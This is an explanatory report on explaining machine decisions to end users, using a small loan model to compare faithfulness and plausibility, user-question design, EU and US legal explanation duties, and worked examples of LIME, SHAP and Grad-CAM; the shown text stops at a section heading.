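# Explaining intelligent machines' decisions to users through visualisation and logical reasoning: research questions, methods and evidence

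## What it means to explain a machine's decision to a user

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to explain to people what a computer system did and why. The systems range from medical programs with hand-written rules to neural networks that classify images and language models that answer questions. Much of the work serves the engineers who build these systems, but end users have different needs. An end user is someone who did not build the system but acts on its output or is affected by it. Examples include a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis and a person whose bank has turned down their loan application.

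A small loan model can show most of the difficulties in explaining a decision. It takes three yes/no facts about an applicant: whether the payment record is clean (H), whether income is sufficient (I) and whether debt is low (D). It approves the loan if H and (I or D) is true. Applicant A has sufficient income, high debt and a bad record. Applicant B meets none of the three conditions. The model refuses both, and both ask why.

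| Clean record (H) | Sufficient income (I) | Low debt (D) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | refuse |
| no | yes | no | refuse (applicant A) |
| no | no | yes | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse (applicant B) |

"Your payment record is bad" is a true answer for both A and B. It is useful to A, who would move to the second row and get the loan if the record were clean and nothing else changed. B might respond to the same answer by spending two years repairing the record, only to move to the fourth row and still not get the loan, because B also needs either more income or less debt.

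A lender in the United States that denies credit must state its "principal reasons", and these must describe the factors it actually considered or scored. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces this duty to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The federal consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025 and changed other parts of the rule in 2026, but lenders must still give accurate reasons. They need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a bare list is acceptable. Such a list of all three factors would overstate what B has to fix, because fixing the record and one of the other two is enough.

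### Reading the model, or explaining it afterwards

The loan model is a single line, so anyone who can read it already has the explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that decisions with serious consequences should be based on readable models like this one. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, which needs more than 130 inputs. A list of three if-then rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicted re-arrest as well as COMPAS did.

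The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which somebody makes after training, often from the model's behaviour alone. Suppose A and B cannot see the formula, and an analyst who has watched many decisions offers them a summary: the model approves people with clean records. That summary matches the loan model in seven of the eight rows but fails in the fourth, where B would end up after repairing the record. Rudin raises this kind of objection to post-hoc explanations. If an explanation agrees with the model only 90% of the time, a person given that explanation cannot tell whether their case is among the 10% it gets wrong.

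An explanation that matches a model's outputs may not use the same inputs. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But, as Rudin points out, age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce many of the outputs of one that never receives it. She says COMPAS may not depend on race beyond that correlation.

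The usual argument against always using a readable model is that it is supposed to be less accurate. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth for structured data with meaningful inputs. In her own project on power failures in New York City, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1%. Loan applications are also structured data of this kind. Photographs and free text are harder, and she grants that deep learning brings large gains in computer vision, though she thinks designers can build some interpretability into those models too.

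Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language networks that gives some words more weight than others. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, argued that opacity is a matter of degree and depends partly on what the reader already knows. Most people can easily follow three conditions, but almost nobody could follow three thousand, even if each were as plain as "income is sufficient".

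Explanations also differ in scope. "The model refuses everyone with a bad record" describes general behaviour, while "a clean record would have got you this loan" describes one decision. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* calls methods that explain single predictions "local" and methods that cover a whole dataset "global". Applicants mostly want local explanations, but they go wrong when they apply them to other cases. The statement that a clean record would have got the loan is true of A and false of B, though the same formula refused them both.

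### Faithful, convincing and trusted

Suppose a clerk tells A that the debt was too high. This explanation has plausibility, meaning that a person finds it convincing, because lenders do worry about debt and A has plenty. But it lacks faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the system actually did. With low debt, A moves only to the fifth row, where the model still refuses. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The clerk's explanation would lead an observer to predict, wrongly, that the model would approve A with low debt.

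Jacovi and Goldberg consider an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to be possibly the worst kind. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. Asking the judge whether the explanation looks faithful would not help, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and need no explanation. A test of faithfulness therefore has to involve the system itself. Because an explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, they argue for measuring how faithful it is rather than classifying it as faithful or unfaithful.

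Even an explanation intended to be faithful involves choices. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo for picking the reasons in a refusal notice. It compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant, divides the difference in risk score among the factors, and lists those with the largest shares. Suppose an applicant has four problems. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The procedure assigns 2 of the joint 4 points to each factor in the pair, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would have removed all 4 points, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the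 figure for credit use was a clerical mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

A notice that ranks factors by what correcting each one alone would achieve also fails. Shanklin and colleagues note that when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both problems rank as having no effect. Applicant B is in a similar position. No single change would get B the loan, so a list of single changes that would have worked is empty.

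A person can also trust a system a great deal without knowing how it works. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) defines trust as the willingness of end users to adopt a system and believe its conclusions. Reviewing early explanation programs in *Explaining reasoning*, Southwick (1991) observed that some explanations leave people happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it. He proposed judging an explanation by whether its user can act on the conclusion or refute it. By that standard the clerk failed A, even if A left the bank satisfied.

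Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. People may have to use a system they distrust. Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. A user who accepts every suggestion from a highly accurate system will do well on average but still be unable to pick out the bad ones, so a high rate of agreement is poor evidence that an explanation has worked. Convincing explanations can make bad suggestions even harder to pick out. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, cite studies in which people often found a language model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong.

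Better decisions by users do not establish that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights parts of a text. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers. An explanation can therefore help users decide when to follow a system even if, like these highlights, it has no connection to how the system reached its decision.

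### What a picture offers and what logic offers

A picture lets people compare many values at a glance. In the table above, the four rows with a bad record sit together, so readers can see at once that all four end in refusal. A reader of the formula has to work that out. Larkin and Simon (1987) explain this advantage in general terms in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*. Sentences present information in sequence, while a diagram organises it by location, which reduces search when related items are grouped together. A diagram also often shows what sentences leave implicit and a reader would otherwise have to compute. For a realistic loan model with forty inputs, the obvious picture is a bar chart of attributions, which are numbers showing how much each input pushed the output up or down.

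A logical explanation is a statement that someone can check. For example, checking four rows of the loan model's table shows whether the statement "If the record is bad, the model refuses, whatever the income and debt" is true. A bar chart with a long bar for the payment record doesn't show whether mending the record would be enough, which is what B most needs to know. With thirty yes/no facts, the table would have more than a billion rows, but a program that reasons over the formula can often prove such a statement without listing them.

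The division between visualisation and logical reasoning is partly a matter of habit. Logicians have shown that diagrams can also be used to give rigorous proofs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Neither form is an explanation until someone draws a conclusion from it. Sokol and Flach define explainability as reasoning about transparent insights into a system, using what the person already knows, which leads to understanding.

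### From MYCIN to language models

MYCIN was a 1970s program that advised physicians on infections, using rules that its builders had collected from medical experts. According to the project's retrospective, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, explaining the program's reasoning was a major goal early on, though not a primary focus when MYCIN was first conceived. One of the developers, Edward Shortliffe, had added a debugging command that displayed the current rule in Lisp code. The team realised that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a physician. Another member, Randall Davis, then turned the command into WHY and added HOW.

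*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session between a physician and the program MYCIN. The physician types WHY in response to a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and MYCIN prints the rule it is working on. It has already established three properties of the organism. If the infection also began outside hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence, 0.8 on the program's certainty scale, that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY gives the reason for establishing the family, which is that it will help to identify the organism. The command HOW gives the grounds for a conclusion. When the physician asks how MYCIN established the result of a staining test, the program prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

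Those answers came from the rules the program was running, so they stayed close to how it made its decisions, but they did not give the reasons for the rules. One MYCIN rule advised against tetracycline for children under seven. The reason is that the drug discolours young children's teeth, and Southwick uses the case to show how baffling a rule can be without its justification. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* records Davis's own remark that MYCIN did not have the knowledge to answer other senses of "why". In a survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for an acceptable advice program. The retrospective also lists understanding as a reason to explain, separately from acceptance and persuasion.

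Models that learn from data then displaced hand-written rules in much of the field. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that this happened because if-then rules captured only the shallowest layer of expertise and missed the intuitions that make someone an expert. That seems too sweeping, given how well the three-rule list did against COMPAS, but it fits tasks such as understanding language much better. The learned models were harder to explain. Preece (2018) wrote in *Asking 'Why' in AI* that a trace of rules may or may not help a reader, whereas the weights of a many-layered neural network are unlikely to inform anyone. Researchers turned to post-hoc methods such as the heat map, which overlays attributions on an image, with brighter areas marking the parts that supposedly counted more.

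Language models have brought back explanations in words. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, studies three forms: highlights on the input text, free-text explanations, and reasoning traces, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. A reasoning trace can look like MYCIN's replies, but MYCIN printed the rules it was using. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to the workings behind either. A growing body of research questions how faithful such text is. Felder and Miller (2025), in *ReTrace*, found reasoning traces so wordy and complex that they built interactive visualisations of them.

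Applicants A and B, the physician at the MYCIN terminal and the reader of a reasoning trace all raise the same three research questions:

1. How can pictures and logical reasoning make a system's decisions understandable to the people who use them or whom they affect?
2. Which existing methods do this, and how do they work?
3. Where does an explanation fail to match what the system did?

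## Finding out what the user needs to know

A loan officer, an auditor and applicant A may all ask why the loan model refused A, but each needs a different answer. A wants a loan, the officer must decide whether to accept the refusal, and the auditor wants to know how the bank treats applicants in general. The first step in explaining a decision is therefore to find out who is asking and what they intend to do with the answer. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, complained that most work in the field relied instead on researchers' own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He added that the experts who understand a model best are in a poor position to judge what is useful to a lay user.

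### The questions people ask

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*, describe an early list of user questions by Lim and Dey. Some concern the system's state: which inputs it used, what else it could have produced and how certain it is. Others concern how it reached its output: why, why not, what if, and how to get a different result. Lim and Dey first found that answering "why" and "why not" improved people's understanding and trust the most. They later found that people with the same goal asked different questions, so a designer cannot tell from the goal alone what a user will ask.

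In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) used interviews with 20 design practitioners to help compile a longer list, the XAI Question Bank. An updated version has nine categories, including how the system works in general, how well it performs, what data it learned from, what its output is for and what would keep the decision the same. A customer with a clean record, sufficient income and low debt might ask the last of these before borrowing more. More debt would not change the decision, because the loan model approves anyone with a clean record and sufficient income.

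A user who asks "why was I refused?" is usually making an unspoken comparison. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He found that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, which he calls the foil. A has sufficient income and expected a yes, so A is asking why the model refused instead of approving. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) gives two reasons why this matters. People ask contrastive questions when an event has surprised them, and contrastive answers are easier both to give and to follow. If the model has forty inputs, the answer can leave out those that did not prevent A's approval.

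*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that people often conflate contrastive and counterfactual explanations. A contrastive explanation gives the difference between two outcomes, while a counterfactual one identifies a small change in the inputs that would lead to another outcome. If the bank could also refer applications to a manager, "why did you refuse me instead of referring me?" would be a separate question from "what would get me a loan?" The distinction is less clear when the only possible answers are yes and no.

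Miller also found that people expect an explanation to select one or two causes from a possibly infinite number. They find causes more satisfying than statistics, so "the bank refuses most people with your record" would leave applicant A still wondering why. This evidence comes from people explaining things to other people. Miller expects it to apply to machines too, partly because people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, but this still needs testing. People may also need more than the explanation they expect. Applicant B might be satisfied with a single cause, but needs to hear about more than the payment record.

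### Drawing the questions out

Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, built a design process around the questions users want answered. They tried it with a team whose neural network predicted which patients were at risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay. The team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses for 45 to 60 minutes each. The interviewers first asked how participants already assessed risk, then had them imagine using the system and say what they would ask it. For each question, they asked why the person wanted to know and what a good answer would look like.

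The nine participants produced 54 questions, between three and twelve each. One participant with long experience of AI asked twelve, including what a patient's main risk factors were, what she could change in the patient's care, and which medical conditions the patients in the training data had. She volunteered that she wanted reasons she could act on. She also asked what had worked for similar patients. No explanation of the model can answer that, because a change that lowers the predicted risk may not help the patient. A team that hears such a question early can look for other evidence, or at least warn users.

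Experience with AI affected how many questions people thought of, so a short list may reflect unfamiliarity with AI more than a lack of need. An interviewer can use the question bank as a checklist to prompt people who run out of questions. Liao and colleagues also recommend it to teams that have little access to users.

A workshop can serve the same purpose as interviews. In *Assessing Demand for Transparency in Intelligent Systems Using Machine Learning*, Vorm gave graduate students in human-computer interaction five short stories about imaginary systems, including one that recommended cancer treatments and one that recommended restaurants. The students wrote on sticky notes what they would ask before following each recommendation, then grouped the notes on a whiteboard. The seven kinds of information they identified were the data, uncertainty, the system's logic, its reliability, personalisation,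 its confidence and what other people had done. Their needs varied with how much was at stake, their role and how far the system relied on outside data. They also wanted to know things unrelated to the system's reasoning, such as how current the data was or how many others had rejected the same recommendation. The method is easier to apply to other groups, such as loan applicants, than the results are, because the participants were students of interface design.

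Once a team has draft explanations, it can ask people to choose between them. In the survey for *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), participants saw 32 loan scenarios, each with two pieces of feedback from a bank official, and picked the one they thought was more useful to the customer. These choices show which feedback people prefer, but participants who do not know the model cannot tell whether that feedback would get the customer a loan.

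People do not notice all their own needs, so Wang and colleagues start from known errors in reasoning. A doctor who sees a predicted diagnosis first may look only for findings that confirm it, so the team proposes showing the findings first. They explored their designs with 14 clinicians but did not measure whether diagnostic errors fell. Under the same approach, the loan officer would see A's income, debt and record before the word "refuse".

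### Matching each question to an explanation

Users often fail to notice that an explanation does not answer their question. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed nine people with no training in machine learning three explanations of a credit-limit decision: a bar chart of attributions, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the score would change as a single input varied. They asked four questions about each explanation, and no single explanation could answer all four. When the answer was missing, people rarely said so. All nine used the shape of the curves to judge which inputs had mattered most, although the curves do not show this. Seven assumed that the inputs in the counterfactual were the most important ones. Four took the bars as a guide to how they should change each input.

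That last mistake could cost A money. A common way of calculating attributions counts A's high debt as a small factor towards refusal, but paying off the debt would not change the decision as long as the record is bad.

Putting all three explanations on one dashboard did not reliably correct the errors. Xuan and colleagues then ran an online study with 316 people, in which the correct answer to some questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who had only the explanation and a brief note about it recognised 28.7% of these questions for the bar chart and 16.4% for the curves. Another group first practised with a chatbot that pointed out when the explanation could not answer a question, said why, and showed one that could. They recognised 65.7% and 60.6%. Pointing out the limit without showing the alternative helped less (49.7% and 34.3%). This suggests that designers should state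 which questions an explanation cannot answer and where users can find the answers.

Liao and colleagues offer a guide that links questions to methods, but only as a suggestion. The table below simplifies their guide and adds a medium for each answer.

| Question | Kind of explanation | Medium | Reason for the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this decision? | Attributions, or a sufficient reason: a smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the others are | Bar chart for attributions, sentence for a sufficient reason | People can compare many bars at a glance, but a guarantee needs exact wording |
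| Why not the other decision? | Minimal change set: a smallest set of facts that could flip the decision if they varied | Sentence or short list | The answer covers only the facts that stood in the way |
| How do I get the other decision? | Counterfactual: a specific altered case, close to the real one, that the system would have decided differently | Sentence, or the two cases side by side | The person needs a target to aim for |
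| What if this fact were different? | A new run of the model with that fact altered | Slider or line chart | The user can try the case they have in mind, or see a whole range of values |
| What would keep the decision the same? | Sufficient reason | Sentence | The user learns which facts must not change |
| How sure is it? | Probability for this case, and past errors on similar cases | Number with a few words of context | A single figure needs no chart, but means little without a comparison |
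| How does it work in general? | Rules, or average attributions over many cases | Table or tree diagram if small, otherwise a chart | Exceptions are easier to find in a full layout |
| What data does it use? | The person's recorded facts, and a description of the training data | Text or table | The person can check the facts against their own papers |

A asks "why not?" and "how do I get the other decision?", and one sentence can answer both: "The model turned you down because of your payment record, and would have approved you if that record had been clean and everything else the same." A chart would add little. A should also see the recorded payments, because a mistake in them might be the quickest thing to fix.

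The loan officer sees many applicants and can disagree with the model. A bar chart helps the officer scan a case. If A is about to pay off the debt, the officer can try that change and see that the refusal stands. "How sure is it?" is harder to answer. The loan model is a fixed formula, so its output is certain, but the officer really wants to know how likely A is to repay, and the formula does not estimate that. The bank would have to look at its repayment records, which do not cover the people it refused.

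An auditor wants to know how the model works in general, and especially about exceptions, so the selected causes that suit A are of little use. If the model uses three facts, the auditor can read the answer from the full table of eight rows. If it uses forty, a proof that nobody with a bad record can get a loan would be more useful than a chart of average attributions, which cannot rule out a rare exception.

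### Users who cannot see the chart

Several of these media rely on the user being able to see. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies that evaluated explanations with users. Three mentioned accessibility, mainly colour blindness, and only one of those included participants who reported any visual impairment.

The researchers then built a web page that predicted traffic flow and explained its predictions in four ways, two simplified and two detailed, each with a text description for screen readers. Ten people with sight loss signed up for an online session. Four came and one had to leave because of technical problems, so the findings rest on two blind people and one with low vision. All three thought that the detailed explanations contained more information but that the simplified ones gave a better overall understanding. Participants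 preferred paragraphs or simple points to complex charts, and found tables hard to picture even when the software read the row headers aloud. Peixoto and colleagues call these results preliminary.

A description of a chart may not answer the user's question. The text for one detailed chart told listeners to observe whether an input's values went with increases or decreases in the prediction, which someone who cannot see the chart is unable to do. One participant struggled with that explanation despite the description. The loan model's table would be tedious to listen to, since a screen reader would have to go through 32 cells. A single sentence has the same content: "Without a clean record the model always refuses; with one, it approves if income is sufficient or debt is low." Many sighted applicants might also prefer the sentence.

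### What the law requires an explanation to contain

Lenders cannot leave all these choices to user research, because lawmakers and courts have already decided part of what an explanation must contain. The most detailed account is the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused CK, a customer, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her, including a score, showed very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had classed her as not creditworthy.

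The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitled CK to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, which makes faithfulness a legal requirement. It held that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people contest the decision. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to receive information including the mathematical formula. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

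According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used, and how. The Court suggested that it could also be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The GDPR's preamble calls for plain language and "additionally, where appropriate, visualisation", so a chart may accompany the words but should not replace them.

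This right applies when automated processing alone produces the decision. Protection under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive is broader, applying whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, according to the European Parliament's summary. Consumers can then ask for human intervention, including a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment and its logic, according to the text that Lawplayer reproduces. Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023) reported that member states were to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026.

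Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of output from certain high-risk systems, even if a loan officer signs them. A person significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already give this right. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

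It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026) reported that lawmakers had agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The law firm VdA gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the delay concerns Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. But it depends on the classification of high-risk systems in Chapter III, so an applicant who relied on it before December 2027 might not succeed.

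The American duty is lighter, since a bare list of accurate reasons is still enough in late 2026. An American lender could therefore give A "payment record" as the only reason, whereas a European lender that followed the Court's suggestion would add that a clean record would have changed the result. The difference matters more to B, who would have to guess from a bare list which combination of changes is enough.

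### Choosing the measure of success first

Before building an explanation, a team should decide how to judge it. Liao and colleagues derive their measures from the needs that users described in the interviews. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 articles and sorts the many available measures into six dimensions. An earlier scheme that it cites separates the quality of an explanation and users' satisfaction with it from what users understand and how well they perform.

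A suitable measure for applicants is whether they can name a set of changes that would get them the loan. For loan officers, it is whether they overrule the model when it is wrong and follow it when it is right. A team could test an auditor's explanation by planting a fault in the model and seeing whether the auditor finds it. Satisfaction is easier to measure in all three cases, and a team that has already built its explanation will be tempted to measure only that. But B might give the highest satisfaction rating to a notice that mentions only the payment record.

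## Drawing which inputs counted: bar charts and heat maps

A bar chart for the loan officer needs a number for each bar, but neither the loan model's formula nor a neural network contains a ready-made score for a single fact such as income. A team has to compute these scores, called attributions, usually by altering the inputs and recording how the output changes. LIME and SHAP are well-known methods for bar charts, and Grad-CAM is a common one for heat maps.

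### LIME: trying out similar cases

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on a model that nobody can look inside. It has four steps:

1. Make altered copies of the case. In a text, LIME removes words at random. In a photograph, it greys out patches.
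2. Run the model on each copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight, so that copies closer to the original count for more.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, to the recorded outputs. Its coefficients are the attributions.

In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the original model's output for an altered copy z of the case, and z′ lists which parts the copy kept. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the copy's distance D from the original case grows, and the width σ sets how quickly it shrinks. Ω(g) penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to limit the explanation to a chosen number of inputs, K.

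Applicant A (bad record, sufficient income, high debt) has only eight possible versions, so LIME can try them all. Suppose a version's weight halves with each fact changed, from 1 for A to 0.125 when all three are changed. The best-fitting sum then gives −0.78 to the record, +0.22 to income and −0.11 to debt. With equal weights, the figures are −0.75, +0.25 and −0.25. Changing this setting in the explanation software more than doubles the length of the debt bar, although A and the loan model stay the same.

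The fit is also inexact. With the halving weights, the sum gives A a score of 0.04, although the loan model outputs 0, because no weighted sum can fully reproduce "and" and "or". Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a faithful explanation of this form may not exist if the model is far from a weighted sum even near the case. The choice of parts also limits what the method can explain. Greying out patches cannot explain a model that labels every sepia photograph "retro", because every patch is sepia.

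With many inputs, LIME tries only a random sample of copies, so two runs on the same case can produce different bars. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned that users should not overlook such sources of uncertainty.

LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a program that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program was right 94% of the time on messages outside its training set, but for one message the longest bars were for words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The program had learned a quirk of the collection, and anyone who knew what the words meant could see this from the chart.

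### Shapley values and SHAP

Users of LIME choose the weights themselves. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) instead uses a fixed rule from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a team's winnings among its players according to what each one adds. In the paper's method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output.

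For any set S of inputs, let v(S) be the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others vary. If there are n inputs, the attribution φᵢ for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the average output when the value of i becomes known in addition to the values in S. The formula is equivalent to revealing A's facts one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change each fact makes.

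Suppose all eight combinations of facts are equally likely. The loan model approves three of them, so the average approval rate, known as the base value, is 0.375. If the debt is high, the rate drops to 0.25. If income is also sufficient, it rises to 0.5, and if the record is also bad, it falls to 0. The last of the six orders in this table adds the facts in that sequence.

| Order in which the facts become known | Record | Income | Debt |
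|---|---|---|---|
| record, income, debt | −0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| record, debt, income | −0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| income, record, debt | −0.5 | +0.125 | 0 |
| income, debt, record | −0.5 | +0.125 | 0 |
| debt, record, income | −0.25 | 0 | −0.125 |
| debt, income, record | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.125 |
| **Average** | **−0.417** | **+0.083** | **−0.042** |

The three averages add up to −0.375, which takes the base value of 0.375 down to the actual output of 0.

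Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain an output as a sum, only Shapley values have three properties together. The scores and the base value add up exactly to the output. An input that is missing from the case scores zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other inputs, its score cannot fall. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee the first or third property. Lundberg and Lee also worked out which weights would make LIME's fitting step produce Shapley values, and called the result Kernel SHAP. Shortcuts like Kernel SHAP are necessary because forty inputs have more than a trillion subsets.

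The result is unique only for a given definition of v. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) point out that each definition gives different Shapley values, and they argue that SHAP's definition can produce misleading scores.

### What applicant A's chart shows

A's chart has a long bar to the left of zero for the record, a short one to the right for income and a shorter one to the left for debt. SHAP software also draws a waterfall plot, which lays the bars end to end from the base value (0.375) to the output (0). A force plot packs them into a single strip, with red for inputs that raised the output and blue for inputs that lowered it.

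A bad record guarantees refusal, so A's income did not help at all. Its +0.083 comes entirely from orders in which income becomes known before the record does. A reader would probably conclude, correctly, that the record mattered most, and also that income helped and that debt hurt.

The bars do not show what would happen if A changed something. A clean record would raise A's score from 0 to 1, an approval, but removing the record's bar from the sum would suggest a rise to only 0.417. The new chart would have +0.417 for the record, +0.292 for income and −0.083 for debt. The income bar would more than triple and the debt bar would double, though A's income and debt had not changed.

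Applicant B has the same bad record as A, but B's scores are −0.208 for the record and −0.083 each for income and debt. The record's bar is half as long in B's chart as in A's because B's income and debt account for part of the result. The record has the longest bar in both charts, and neither chart shows that A needs one change and B needs two.

Readers can make a similar mistake with plots covering many people. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a medical model whose SHAP values for age are higher for older patients. A doctor might conclude that the model would give a patient a higher prediction if that patient were older. That does not follow, because the SHAP values of other inputs, such as chest pain brought on by exercise, may also depend on age. The inference is safe only for models in which each input contributes separately.

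*FINCH* (2025) tested a display that included a drawing of how inputs work together. All the participants struggled with that part, although they were highly experienced in machine learning. Three eventually felt they understood it.

### Grad-CAM: a heat map from inside the network

A photograph has too many pixels for a bar chart. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a heat map for convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers of pattern detectors. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly its pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM normally uses the last of these layers, where the patterns are complex enough to correspond to parts of objects and the grid still records where those parts are.

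The user picks a class, such as "cat". For every cell in a feature map, the method calculates how much the network's cat score would change if that cell's value rose slightly. The average over all the cells is the map's weight, α. Grad-CAM then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results and sets negative values to zero:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

heat map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ × Aᵏ )

Here y is the score for the class, Aᵏ is the k-th feature map, Z is the number of cells in that map, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

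Take two feature maps of two cells by two, [1, 0; 0, 2] and [0, 3; 1, 0], with weights 0.5 and −0.4.

| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| top right | 0 | 3 | −1.2 | 0 |
| bottom left | 0 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| bottom right | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The heat map is [0.5, 0; 0, 1.0], so the bottom right is brightest. The largest value in the weighted sum, in magnitude, was the −1.2 in the top right, which was evidence against the class. The method sets negative values to 0, so that corner is blank, and a viewer cannot tell evidence against "cat" from background that made no difference. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because they want the regions that support the class, and because the maps sometimes spread beyond the object when negative values were kept.

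The weights depend on the class, so a photograph of a cat and a dog gives one map for "cat" and another for "dog". Some earlier methods that scored individual pixels gave almost the same picture for both. Selvaraju and colleagues also multiplied their map by one of these pixel-level pictures, which brought out details such as the cat's stripes.

### Choices that change the picture

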